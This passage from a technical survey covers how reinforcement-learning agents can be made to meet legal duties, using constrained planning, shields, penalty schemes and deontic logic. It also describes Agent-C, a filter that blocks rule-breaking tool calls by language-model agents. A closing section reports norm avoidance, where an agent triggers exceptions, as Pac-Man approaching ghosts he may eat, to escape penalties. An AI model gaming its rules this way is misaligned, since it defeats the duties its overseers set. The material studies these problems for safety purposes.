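An agent that faces a fine also looks ahead, because it weighs today's work against the chance of being fined later. But it doesn't take the required probability of compliance into account. In the working example, a fine of 50 makes the agent start filing on day 2, whether the designer wants breaches in at most 5% of runs or at most 1%. An agent bound by such a limit also has to work out how late it can start and still meet the limit.

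### The latest safe starting point

Each attempt to file fails with probability 0.2. For a limit of 1%, two attempts are not enough, because both fail in 4% of cases. Three are enough, because all three fail in only 0.8%. In general, if attempts succeed independently with probability *p* and the limit is δ, the agent needs *n* attempts, where *n* is the smallest whole number with

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

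With a deadline of 30 days and one attempt a day, the agent can do ordinary work until day 27 but must start filing on day 28. If attempts succeeded only half the time, it would need seven and have to start on day 24. An agent that may randomise can wait slightly longer. In the working example with a 1% limit, it can skip the attempt on day 1 with about 6% probability.

When the chance of success changes from day to day, the planner has to work backwards. Write *m*(*s*,*q*) for the lowest probability of breach that any policy can achieve from a state of the product MDP. It is 1 once the duty is breached and 0 once the firm has filed. Everywhere else,

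m(s,q) = min over a of Σ P( (s′,q′) | (s,q), a ) m(s′,q′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In the working example, *m* is 20% with one day left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. If the regulator's website were closed on day 3, *m* would be 4% on day 1, so no plan could meet a 2% limit.

A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead misses the latest safe start. Suppose the deadline is day 30 and a program plans only the next two days each morning. Before day 29, its plans don't include the deadline, so they count filing only as a lost day of work. It therefore starts on day 29, with two attempts left, and breaches the duty in 4% of runs. A program that plans three days at a time starts on day 28 and breaches it in 0.8%. The planner must therefore look at least as many days ahead as the number of attempts it needs. Alternatively, the designer can compute the latest safe start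 in advance and add a rule that the agent must file every day from then until it succeeds. Even a planner that looks only one day ahead can follow this rule.

Other duties can force an earlier start. Suppose one report is due on day 5 and another on day 6, and the firm reserves three days for each. The second report needs days 4 to 6, so the firm has to start the first on day 1. If the first report were the only one, the firm could wait until day 3 to start it.

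### A linear program over expected visits

The designer can tell from the latest safe start whether a plan can meet the limit. To find the best plan that does, the designer can solve a linear program, which optimises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its variables are the expected numbers of visits to each state-action pair of the product MDP at each step. Each is also a probability, because a run visits only one pair per step.

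In the working example, only the days on which the report is still outstanding involve a choice. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the agent tries to file on day 1, and *w*₁ the probability that it does ordinary work instead. Let *f*₂ be the probability that the report is still outstanding on day 2 and the agent tries to file, and so on. The program is:

minimise 3*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ subject to

- *f*₁ + *w*₁ = 1
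- *f*₂ + *w*₂ = 0.2*f*₁ + *w*₁
- *f*₃ + *w*₃ = 0.2*f*₂ + *w*₂
- 0.2*f*₃ + *w*₃ ≤ 0.02
- no variable is negative

The objective is the expected work lost. The equations ensure that the report is outstanding on a given day only if the agent did not file it the day before, either because its attempt failed or because it made no attempt. The inequality limits the probability of breach.

The solution is *f*₁ = 0.625, *w*₁ = 0.375, *f*₂ = 0.5 and *f*₃ = 0.1, with *w*₂ and *w*₃ at zero. It loses 1.875 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.475 units of work. The designer turns it into a policy by dividing each *f* by *f* + *w* for the same day, which gives the 2% policy from the earlier sections.

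The program also shows why the best policy randomises. A linear program that has a solution always has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be nonnegative. Without the breach limit, the example has three equations, so three nonzero variables are enough, one action for each day, and no randomisation is needed. The breach limit allows a fourth nonzero variable, which in the solution is a second action on day 1, so the policy chooses between two actions at random that day.

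### Learning such a plan without known probabilities

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, carry out the whole procedure, from a formula with time limits to a learned policy. They use signal temporal logic, which applies temporal operators with time intervals to numerical measurements such as a robot's position. One of their formulas is

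□[0,12] ( ◇[0,2] *A* ∧ ◇[0,2] *B* )

It requires a robot to visit regions *A* and *B* at least once each in every three consecutive steps, for 13 overlapping periods. A firm that must inspect two machines every three days has the same kind of duty.

The method tracks the formula with a counter for each region. The counter for *A* jumps to 3 when the robot visits *A* and falls by one at each step spent elsewhere, so it is above zero exactly when the last three steps include a visit. For a requirement that something stay true, the counter instead records how many steps in a row it has been true. A flag records whether every period so far has met the formula. The robot moves on a 4 × 4 grid, so the enlarged problem has 16 positions × 4 × 4 counter values × 3 flag values = 768 states. The probability of satisfying the formula is the probability of ending with the flag at 1. The task is to minimise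 movement cost while keeping this probability above a threshold.

If the transition probabilities are known, the linear program solves this problem exactly. If they are unknown, Kalagarla and colleagues repeat three steps:

- A standard learning algorithm finds a good policy for the current Lagrange multiplier.
- The program runs this policy many times to estimate how often it visits each state and takes each action.
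- The program adjusts the multiplier according to how often the policy satisfied the formula.

At the end, the program averages the estimated visits over all rounds and turns the averages into a policy, as in the linear program. Averaging solves the problem of ties described in the previous section. In the working example, the learner would start on day 1 in some rounds and on day 2 in others. If it started on day 1 in 62.5% of rounds, the averages would give exactly the 2% policy.

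They tested the method on this task and on another, in which the robot had to reach a corner of a 6 × 6 grid within seven steps and stay there for one more. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93. They estimated the results from 10,000 runs of each learned policy and compared the costs with the exact optimum from the linear program.

| Task | Required probability | Achieved | Cost | Lowest possible cost |
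|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner and stay | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
| Reach the corner and stay | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
| Keep visiting two regions | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

The costs are between 1% and 7% above the optimum. The result of 0.897 is below the required 0.9, but sampling error could explain the gap. However, these problems are tiny, and the learner had unlimited access to a simulator.

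The method's guarantee is approximate. The final policy may miss the required probability by a margin that shrinks as the designer raises *B*, the highest value the multiplier may take. Even with perfect learning and estimates, the proven margin is twice the largest possible total cost, divided by *B*. In the working example, if the largest loss is 3 units on each of three days, the margin is 18/*B*. To guarantee a breach rate of at most 2.1% under a 2% limit, *B* would have to be 18,000, although the correct multiplier is 63.75. A larger *B* also magnifies the effect of estimation errors in the bound on cost. The guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end, so the agent may breach its duty any number of times while it learns.

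### Haviv's example

Backward calculations rely on Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. In 1996 Moshe Haviv published an example of a constrained problem that seems to violate the principle. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) describe and respond to this example.

The expected share of time in "bad" states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability 0.5, the process enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state *y*, where the agent chooses between action *a*, which earns 10 per step, and action *b*, which earns 20 per step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. Choosing *b* makes the overall share 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is too high, so the best policy chooses *a*. But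 an agent that started at *y* with the same 12.5% limit would choose *b*, so the plan that is optimal at the start seems to stop being optimal at *y*.

Chong and colleagues reply that the limit at *y* falls from 12.5% to 5%, because the rest of the plan already uses part of the overall limit. The bad region accounts for 0.5 × 20% = 10 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for the half of cases that reach *y*, or 5% in each of them. Action *b* exceeds 5%, so *a* is still the best choice. They prove that, under standard optimality conditions, the original policy remains optimal at every state it can reach if the limit is adjusted this way.

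The allowed probability of breach can also rise as a plan proceeds. Under the best policy for the working example, the firm has already filed by the start of day 2 half the time, and then it cannot breach the duty. The overall limit of 2% therefore becomes 4% on day 2 if the report is still outstanding, which is exactly the lowest probability of breach that the agent can still achieve. A program that solved the problem again on day 2 with a fresh 2% limit would report that no policy complies, even though the original plan still meets the overall limit. Starting on day 1 every time would not avoid this, because the first attempt still fails in 20% of cases.

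Haviv's objection has some force despite this reply. It seems odd that the right choice at *y* should depend on a region that the agent has already avoided. Chong and colleagues strengthen the objection with an example. A person wants to limit the expected share of time she spends broke to 30%. If she loses a lottery and saves her money, she is broke 20% of the time. She can transfer the unused 10 percentage points to the case in which she wins. If winning is rare enough, the adjusted limit for that case exceeds 100%, so she is allowed to squander all her winnings.

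Similarly, a firm could exploit a limit on how often it breaches its reporting duty. Suppose 1% of its incidents occur at a small subsidiary. If it never reports those and files from day 1 for all others, its overall breach rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008, or about 1.8%. This is within the 2% limit, even though the firm never meets its duty at that subsidiary.

Haviv's remedy requires the limit to hold in every run. In his example, no policy can then comply, because half of the runs enter the bad region. The same happens in the working example, where it is always possible for three attempts to fail. Chong and colleagues instead recommend constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the designer would set separate limits for the regions that follow *a* and *b*, and none for the region the agent cannot avoid. The agent would then choose *b* from either starting point.

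This remedy suits legal duties better. A separate 2% limit for each subsidiary prevents the firm from neglecting any one of them. But the designer should not also set a 2% limit for cases where the first attempt fails, because no policy could meet it.

### Carrying the remaining risk

An agent can keep track of the adjusted limit by storing it in the state. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call this quantity the risk-to-go. McMahan's method, described earlier, divides a risk budget among possible futures in a similar way. When risk is an expected cost, the lowest expected loss from state *x* at step *k* with risk-to-go *r* is

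V_k(x, r) = min over a and r′ of { c(x,a) + E[ V_{k+1}( x′, r′(x′) ) ] }

subject to d(x,a) + E[ r′(x′) ] ≤ r

Here *c* is the loss to minimise and *d* is the constrained cost. The agent chooses an action and a new limit *r*′(*x*′) for each possible next state. The average of these limits, plus any constrained cost incurred now, must not exceed the current limit. If *r* is below the lowest attainable risk, the value is infinite, so the agent never gives a future state a limit that cannot be met from there.

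Once the agent has chosen a plan, the update is simple. The risk-to-go changes at each step by the same amount as the plan's own remaining risk. Chow and Pavone consider only policies that do not randomise, but we can include the random choice on day 1 by treating it as a coin toss that happens before the agent acts. The best policy for the working example then has these values:

| Situation | Probability | Risk-to-go |
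|---|---|---|
| Before the toss on day 1 | 100% | 2% |
| The toss tells the agent to try on day 1 | 62.5% | 0.8% |
| The toss tells the agent to wait on day 1 | 37.5% | 4% |
| Day 2, report outstanding | 50% | 4% |
| Day 3, report outstanding | 10% | 20% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 2% for both day 2 and day 3, because the agent has no risk left once it has filed. A planner that uses these limits can re-solve the problem each morning without finding it infeasible or changing its plan.

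The equation works because expected cost can be built up one step at a time. Chow and Pavone extend it to other measures of risk with this property, which variance lacks. In one of their examples, the first stage costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second stage normally costs another 10. The total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the best permitted plan spends 20 in the second stage whenever the first was free, so that the total is always 20. A firm that had to keep its compliance costs predictable could likewise have a reason to waste money after a first stage that cost less than expected.

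### Shields and the latest safe start

A planner includes the duty in its calculations, whereas a shield blocks or replaces a learner's proposed action only if that action would make the duty impossible to meet. The designer can build a shield from *m*, the lowest attainable probability of breach from a given state. For each proposed action, the shield averages *m* over the possible next states and intervenes if the average exceeds a threshold.

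With a 2% threshold in the working example, the shield blocks ordinary work on day 1, because that choice leads to a breach in 4% of cases even with the best continuation. If the report is still outstanding on day 2 or 3, every action exceeds the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback rule, such as allowing only the safest action. The agent then files from day 1 until it succeeds, breaching the duty in 0.8% of runs and losing 3.24 units of work. The filter that Quint and colleagues tested would intervene only on day 3.

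Risk can build up over a run even if every action stays within a per-action threshold. Suppose an agent takes an action once a day that has a 2% chance of causing an immediate breach and no other effect. The action passes a 2% threshold every day, but after 50 days the probability of at least one breach is about 64%. To limit the total risk, the shield has to compare each action's risk with the risk-to-go, which falls as the agent takes risks.

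*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) applies a filter of this kind to robots that must reach moving targets on time, even while they are learning. The filter subtracts the longest time the journey could take from the time left. Suppose a robot has 40 seconds to reach a charger 30 metres away. It moves at up to 2 metres per second, and wind can slow it by up to 0.5 metres per second. If the charger stands still, the journey takes at most 20 seconds, leaving 20 to spare. If the charger can move away at 0.5 metres per second, it could be 50 metres away by the deadline. The journey could then take 33 seconds, leaving about 7 to spare.

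When there are several targets, the filter first chooses an order in which the robot can reach them all and reserves time for the later ones. The learner can pursue its own reward until the spare time runs low. The filter then makes the smallest change to the learner's movement that still lets the robot meet the deadline.

Yüksel and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations with episodes of 300 steps. In one, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers in every period of 90 steps. It did so in 99.56% of cases during learning. In the other, it had to visit two randomly moving targets within set times, stay at each for ten steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. The rate fell to 95.2%. Robots using the filter also earned less reward than one without it because they had to leave the rewarding area to meet their deadlines.

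Most of the failures were late arrivals. The filter relaxes its condition when the robot cannot move fast enough to meet it, and Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on how late the robot can then be. However, the bound depends on how far the filter relaxes the condition during the run, so the maximum delay isn't known in advance. They describe a late visit as an extended deadline rather than a failed task, which is reasonable for a robot that reaches its charger with some battery left. Under a law with a fixed deadline, the 4.8% of failures in the harder test would be breaches.

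The method also needs a maximum journey time, and the working example has no equivalent. A report might fail any number of times, so in the worst case no amount of time is enough. A shield for such a duty therefore can't guarantee compliance and has to reserve enough attempts to make a breach unlikely.

### Filtering the actions of language-model agents

Filters can also check agents that were not trained on the duty by reinforcement learning. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks the actions of AI agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. A developer writes rules about the sequence of calls, such as "before showing an order's details, confirm that the customer owns the order".

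When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether any continuation of the record could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model generate another. If the model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can regenerate only part of the call.

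Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table shows how often two leading models from 2025 followed the rules, and how often they completed the task while following them.

| Model | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
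| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models followed the rules in 37.8% of cases on average without a filter and in 100% with Agent-C. Two earlier filters reached 82.3% and 73.8%. Agent-C's scores are perfect by design because it never runs a call that its solver rejects. They measure compliance only with the rules as the developer wrote them, so a mistake in translating a policy into those rules would not appear in these figures.

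The filter enforces prohibitions much better than duties to act. A rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. The agent can still close the file at any point before the session ends, so the solver can't reject other calls under this rule. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Kamath and colleagues' system ends the session in an error state, and their proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally.

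The rules also cover the order of calls, not elapsed time. Adding a clock would not be enough for the three-day report, because the solver checks whether a compliant continuation is possible, not how likely it is. On day 2 the firm could still file successfully on day 3, so the filter would let it wait despite a 20% chance of breach.

### Whether the agent needs a model

Many successful reinforcement learners are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions work well without learning to predict the next state. Ashton accepts this but says that models "seem unavoidable" for an agent that must obey the law.

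The experiments of Kalagarla and colleagues count against this as a claim about learning. Their agent met time limits at close to the required probability using Q-learning, a model-free method. Q-learning with timed reward machines, described earlier, doesn't need a model either. In the working example, such a learner would try both actions on day 1, observe how often each eventually led to a breach, and adjust their values, without having to estimate that an attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

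But this kind of learning requires breaches. An untrained agent that chooses at random each day breaches the duty in 21.6% of runs. A learner might compare starting on day 1 with starting on day 2 by handling 400 incidents each way, which would produce about 3 breaches with the earlier start and 16 with the later one. Breaches in a simulator do no harm, but someone has to build the simulator, which is itself a model of the environment. Kalagarla and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated episodes in each round just to estimate how often a policy visited each state.

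Ashton's argument is stronger when the agent must comply while it is still learning, because it cannot wait to see the results of its actions. Even then, the agent may need much less than a full model. Yüksel and colleagues' learner is model-free, and their filter needs only a simple description of movement and limits on the speeds of the robot, the wind and the targets. For many prohibitions, such as the rule on order details, a filter needs only the record of past calls and the current facts.

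If early attempts to file the three-day report do no harm, the firm can minimise its probability of breach without a model by filing every day until an attempt succeeds, whatever the success rate. It needs a model to know whether that probability is below 2% and to decide how long it can safely wait. It also needs one when two duties compete for the same day, to judge which can be postponed.

A lower bound on the success rate is enough to calculate a safe reserve of attempts. If each attempt succeeds at least 80% of the time whatever happened before, the risk that three attempts all fail is at most 0.8%. The agent can also learn such a bound while it acts. Ashton mentions Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns a model and a policy together. But an agent with little experience needs a larger reserve. After five successful filings in a row, the firm can be 95% confident only that the success rate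 is above about 55%. At that rate, it would need six attempts to keep the risk below 1%. It would need 13 successes in a row before it could rely on three attempts with the same confidence.

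## Breach, exceptions and avoidance of duties

The methods described so far divide runs into those that comply and those that do not. Legal rules are more detailed, so an agent also has to learn what to do after a breach, when a duty does not apply, and which of two conflicting duties comes first. For example, a firm that misses the GDPR's 72-hour deadline must still notify the authority and explain the delay. Some traffic rules allow a right turn at a red light if it is safe. A driver taking a dying child to hospital may have a duty to hurry that outranks the speed limit.

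### Can temporal logic express an obligation?

A temporal-logic formula is true or false of a run, so it describes what happens. Suppose two firms each file a report on day 2, one because the law requires it and the other voluntarily. If the labels record only incidents and filings, the two runs are identical, and we cannot use any formula to determine which firm had a duty to file.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the dispute to Governatori's 2015 paper *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. They report that Governatori showed that translating "*p* is obligatory" as □*p* gives permissions the wrong meaning. An act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. If "obligatory" means "always", then "parking is permitted" becomes ¬□¬*park*, which is equivalent to ◇*park*, or "someone will eventually park",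 but a permission can exist even if nobody ever uses it.

Neufeld and her co-authors prove that every other translation fails too. Suppose some formula O expresses "*p* is obligatory when *q*" and is true of exactly the runs that comply with this duty. The negation ¬O should then express "*p* is not obligatory when *q*", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and ¬O must be true of every run. Both O and ¬O would then be true of any run that complies with the duty, which is a contradiction.

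The proof depends on treating truth and compliance as the same thing for permissions as well as duties. A designer who only wants to identify compliant runs does not need this assumption, and can use formulas such as □(*q* → *p*) without claiming that they mean "ought". Other researchers had defended temporal logic on these grounds. Neufeld and her co-authors accept the approach for single duties but object to it for duties that depend on the breach of other duties.

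### How one duty makes another idle

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when another duty is breached. In the classic example, known as "gentle murder", you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently.

In the working example, such a duty could require a firm that misses the three-day deadline to file on day 4, when ordinary work is again worth 1 and an attempt again succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose a designer joins the two duties with "and" and attaches one fine to breaching the combined formula. A run that meets the deadline satisfies the formula because it never triggers the second duty, and a run that misses the deadline breaks the formula whatever happens on day 4. The combined formula is therefore equivalent to the first duty alone, and an agent that has missed the deadline has no reason to file late.

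Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens with any duty and its contrary-to-duty obligation, as long as no other duty conflicts with them. Under a weaker standard they also consider, a run complies if it fulfils either the first duty or the one that replaces it. Under slightly narrower conditions, the first duty then has no effect, so a report on day 4 counts as much as one on day 2. The weaker standard suits laws that accept compensation instead of performance, but in the gentle murder example it permits killing if it is done gently.

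A "pacifist" merchant illustrates both problems. It must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must hand over its goods to the bandits. The only way out of its home leads through a dangerous area. Under the strict standard, the merchant cannot leave home. Under the weaker one, its most profitable route runs through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. The researchers picked these routes by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was still under development, so the example shows only what the formulas allow and doesn't show what a learner would do.

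### A separate fine for each breach

The second duty regains its effect if each duty has its own fine. Suppose the firm pays F₁ if day 3 ends without a successful filing, and F₂ if day 4 does too. As with the single fine, the agent tries on the last day, now day 4, whenever that day's fine, F₂, is above 1.25. With F₁ = 50 and F₂ = 10, it starts on day 2 and keeps trying until it succeeds or day 4 ends. It misses the deadline in 4% of runs, and the report is missing after day 4 in 0.8%. With a single fine of 50 on the combined formula, both figures would be 4%.

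The second fine also affects the agent's behaviour before any breach. The expected loss from missing the deadline is now F₁ + 1 + 0.2F₂, because the agent expects to lose a day's work on day 4 and to pay the second fine in 20% of cases. With F₁ = 60, raising F₂ from 10 to 20 increases this loss from 63 to 65, past the 63.75 at which the agent starts filing on day 1.

Constraints can also fail to enforce the second duty. A firm can breach it only in runs where it has already missed the deadline, so if the designer limits each breach to 2% of runs, the second limit has no effect and the agent can ignore day 4 altogether. To make the agent always try on day 4, the designer has to set the second limit at 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%.

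### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use separate penalties in their 2024 method, normative restraining bolts, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An earlier version by other researchers rewarded compliance, which can encourage an agent to prolong the run, as calculated in the section on penalties. Neufeld and colleagues instead penalise violations, following the logician A. R. Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a statement that failing to meet it necessarily leads to a sanction.

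The designer writes a breach formula for each duty and assigns it a weight *w*ᵢ. Each formula has its own automaton in the product MDP. At each step, the agent receives

*r*(*s*,*a*) − (the sum of *w*ᵢ over all duties *i* whose automaton registers a breach at that step)

The labels cover actions as well as states, because many norms forbid an act whatever its result.

An automaton for a breach formula would normally stay in its "breached" state forever, since "a breach eventually occurs" remains true once one has occurred. The agent would then have no reason to avoid a second breach. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach. For punctual and achievement duties, it returns to its starting state. For maintenance duties, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, so the duty remains in force and the agent is penalized for each further step of non-compliance.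 A firm that deletes a record it must keep for six months would be penalized every day until the six months are over. A firm that misses a filing deadline would be penalized only once, so the designer needs to add a contrary-to-duty obligation to make it file late rather than not at all.

The method handles exceptions by adding an offsetting reward. If extracting wood incurs a penalty of 100 but the merchant may do so when it has no wood, the designer adds a second formula, "the merchant extracts wood while carrying none", with a reward of 100. The penalty and reward cancel when the exception applies, but they must occur at the same step, because otherwise discounting would make them unequal.

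Neufeld and colleagues tested three sets of norms, including the sundown deadline described earlier, on one map. They trained the agent for 5,000 episodes in each case. Without norms, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits.

| Norms | Penalties and offsets | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, unload all goods | −5 for entering; −120 for not unloading | Unloads in the first area, which it cannot avoid, and stays out of the second |
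| Do not extract wood, unless carrying none | −100 for extracting wood; +100 if carrying none | Extracts wood once |
| Reach the market before sundown | −50 for arriving late | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The pacifist merchant now behaves as intended, which it did not do under either combined formula. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the resets, it would have entered the second dangerous area too.

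Neufeld and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error. The larger penalty in the first row belongs to the contrary-to-duty obligation, so a larger weight does not mean a more important duty. Each weight only has to outweigh what the merchant gains from a breach, and that gain can change. In the small merchant game from the section on penalties, the penalty for taking wood had to exceed 103.1 when each item sold for 100 at the market. If the price doubled, the penalty would have to exceed 156.3, so a penalty of 120 would no longer deter the merchant. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that multi-objective learning methods could calculate the minimum weights. They leave conflicts between norms to later work, and their table of values would not scale to large environments. They also report only one learned route per test, which is little evidence of reliability.

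### A theorem prover that judges each action

Neufeld's 2022 method uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition in which exceptions and stronger rules can override a rule. At each training step, the program translates the current state and the norms into this logic. A theorem prover then checks whether it can derive a prohibition of the agent's action. If it can, the agent receives a penalty.

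This saves the designer from listing every forbidden combination of state and action. For the red light, the designer only has to write that proceeding is forbidden, that turning right counts as proceeding, that a right turn is permitted if safe, and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The prover works out which rule prevails. Neufeld and her co-authors showed in their other 2022 paper that a program can also use the prover before training, to compile the rules into a temporal-logic formula. But the program has to examine every combination of basic statements, and 20 statements give over a million combinations.

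The agent learns separate values for compliance and for its task. One version ranks them lexicographically, so the agent uses the task value only to choose among the actions with the best compliance value. The size of the penalty then doesn't affect its choice, because doubling the penalty doubles every compliance value and leaves their order unchanged.

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of *Pac-Man*, in which eating a ghost earns 200 points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent and counted eating a ghost as eating a person, which is not benevolent. The agents trained for 9,000 games, then played 1,000 test games. In some tests, a filter also used the prover to block forbidden actions during play.

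| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary learner with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Learner penalised by the prover | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Learner penalised by the prover, with filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevents breaches but makes the agent play worse, because the agent has not learned to plan around the blocked actions. The penalised learner still ate a ghost in about one in seven games. The filter removed almost all of these cases, so most were avoidable and the learner had not found the best compliant policy. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat ghosts, the penalised agent went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, as an exception should allow.

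The prover checks one action in one state, which makes deadlines hard to encode. A designer could include the days left in the state and make filing obligatory when one day is left. Ordinary work on day 3 would then be a breach, but a failed attempt to file would not, because the agent did what the rule required. An agent that puts compliance first would start trying to file on day 3, lose 1 unit of work and never be penalised, although it would miss the deadline in 20% of runs. To prevent this, the designer has to attach the penalty to the missed deadline. The agent then starts on day 1 and loses 3.24 units.

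The method also fails with contrary-to-duty duties. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the prover treats a duty to do *a* as a strict ban on *b* and *c*. If a second rule requires *b* when the agent does not do *a*, the strict ban overrides that rule, and the agent receives the same penalty for *b* as for *c*.

### Ranking duties that conflict

When two norms conflict, Neufeld's agent incurs no penalty if it obeys the stronger one. That is reasonable for the parent on the way to hospital, who did not cause the emergency. However, this rule gives an agent no reason to avoid creating conflicts itself, such as by accepting two jobs when it can finish only one.

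Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan propose resolving conflicts by extending the lexicographic order to the norms themselves. Suppose a firm must file two reports, A and B, within three days and can attempt only one each day. If A ranks first, the firm works on A until it succeeds and then turns to B. It misses A's deadline in 0.8% of runs and B's in 10.4%. Reversing the order swaps these figures but leaves the expected number of missed deadlines at 0.112.

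As when compliance strictly outranks reward, the agent would accept a large increase in the risk to B for a tiny reduction in the risk to A. Neufeld's method also allows thresholds, which make this trade-off less extreme. Once the value for A reaches a set level, the agent treats A as satisfied and turns to B.

### Obligations derived from an agent's reward

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use expected act utilitarianism, a logic with an operator for "ought". Under this logic, an agent ought to ensure something if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. They add a version for whole policies, under which an agent ought to ensure whatever holds when it follows its optimal policy from now on. These obligations can include probabilities and time, such as "with probability at least 98%, the report is eventually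 filed".

On this definition, an agent's duties follow from its reward. In the working example with no fine, the optimal policy never files, so the agent ought to ensure that no report is filed. With a fine of 50, it ought to file on time with probability at least 96%, and with a fine of 100, at least 99.2%. A designer can therefore use the logic to test whether the reward gives the agent the duties that the law imposes, but not to determine what the law requires.

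To run this test, a program computes the optimal policy, deletes the actions that policy never takes from the model, and checks whether the formula holds in what remains. For a model with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, each reported check took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop.

If the optimal policy fails the test, a second program adjusts it. In one example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind and must avoid a playground with a probability of at least 75%. When the probability is below this threshold, the program changes the policy to raise it. Otherwise, it changes the policy to raise expected reward. The probability ended up fluctuating slightly around 75%, and the expected reward was almost 120, compared with 142 for a drone without the duty. Because of these fluctuations, the designer has to check that the final policy meets the threshold.

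Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also let the drone cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint. The policy that used this exception earned less than 40, whereas avoiding the playground earned almost 120. They explain that the policy depended only on the drone's position, so it could not switch to the shorter route after the checkpoint. One bit of memory to record the visit would let it switch.

The logic can express a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies when another is breached, without making either duty redundant. In one formula, if the agent ought to ensure A but A is false, it ought to ensure B at the next step. For example, a medicine cabinet ought to be full, and if it is not, the agent ought to order more medicine. The formula separates the first duty from the fact of its breach, which ordinary temporal logic cannot do. But the agent has the second duty only if its reward makes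 ordering the best response.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy such a formula. Their language can express a deadline directly, using "until" with a maximum number of steps. But their algorithm is written for "until" without a step limit, so a designer would include the number of days left in the state. The algorithm starts from a compliant policy and revises the action in one state at a time, accepting a new action only if it raises the reward and keeps the probability of compliance above a threshold.

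As published, the algorithm measures this probability from the state it is revising, not from the start of the run. On day 3 of the working example, even the best action succeeds only 80% of the time, so no action passes a 98% threshold. The section on planning describes the same error, where a new 2% limit is imposed every morning.

Even if the program measures the probability from the start, it can stop before reaching the best policy, because it changes only one state at a time. Suppose the risk of breach is limited to 5%, and the program starts with a policy that tries to file every day until it succeeds, losing 3.24 units of work. If the program revises day 2 first, it skips that day's attempt, which reduces the loss to 3.2 and raises the risk to 4%. After that, no single change reduces the loss and stays within the limit. The program therefore stops and never reaches the policy that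 starts on day 2, which has the same risk but loses only 1.2 units.

Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this weakness and prove only that the method reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no single permitted change can improve. They tested it on two models, with four and six states, and it found the best policy only on the smaller one. Accepting some random changes helped, but for the formula "avoid the hazard until you reach the goal", at most 42 of 100 runs on the larger model found the best policy. They do not address conflicts between norms.

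### Norm avoidance

All these methods penalise an agent for breaching a duty that is in force, but the agent can also escape the penalty by preventing the duty from applying. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. In one of its examples, dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners were allowed outside to walk their dogs. In another, from the game *Pac-Man*, Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when it is next to him. If eating ghosts earns points, he can gain points by approaching orange ghosts so that he is allowed to eat them.

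Alcaraz calls a norm "defeated" when an exception applies to it. Acting against a norm in force is a violation, while acting against a defeated norm is only non-compliance, which may or may not be avoidance. Alcaraz excuses non-compliance in two situations. In the first, something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. In the second, the agent defeated the norm while lawfully pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise. The formal definition seems to require both excuses, but in the explanation and the tests, either is enough.

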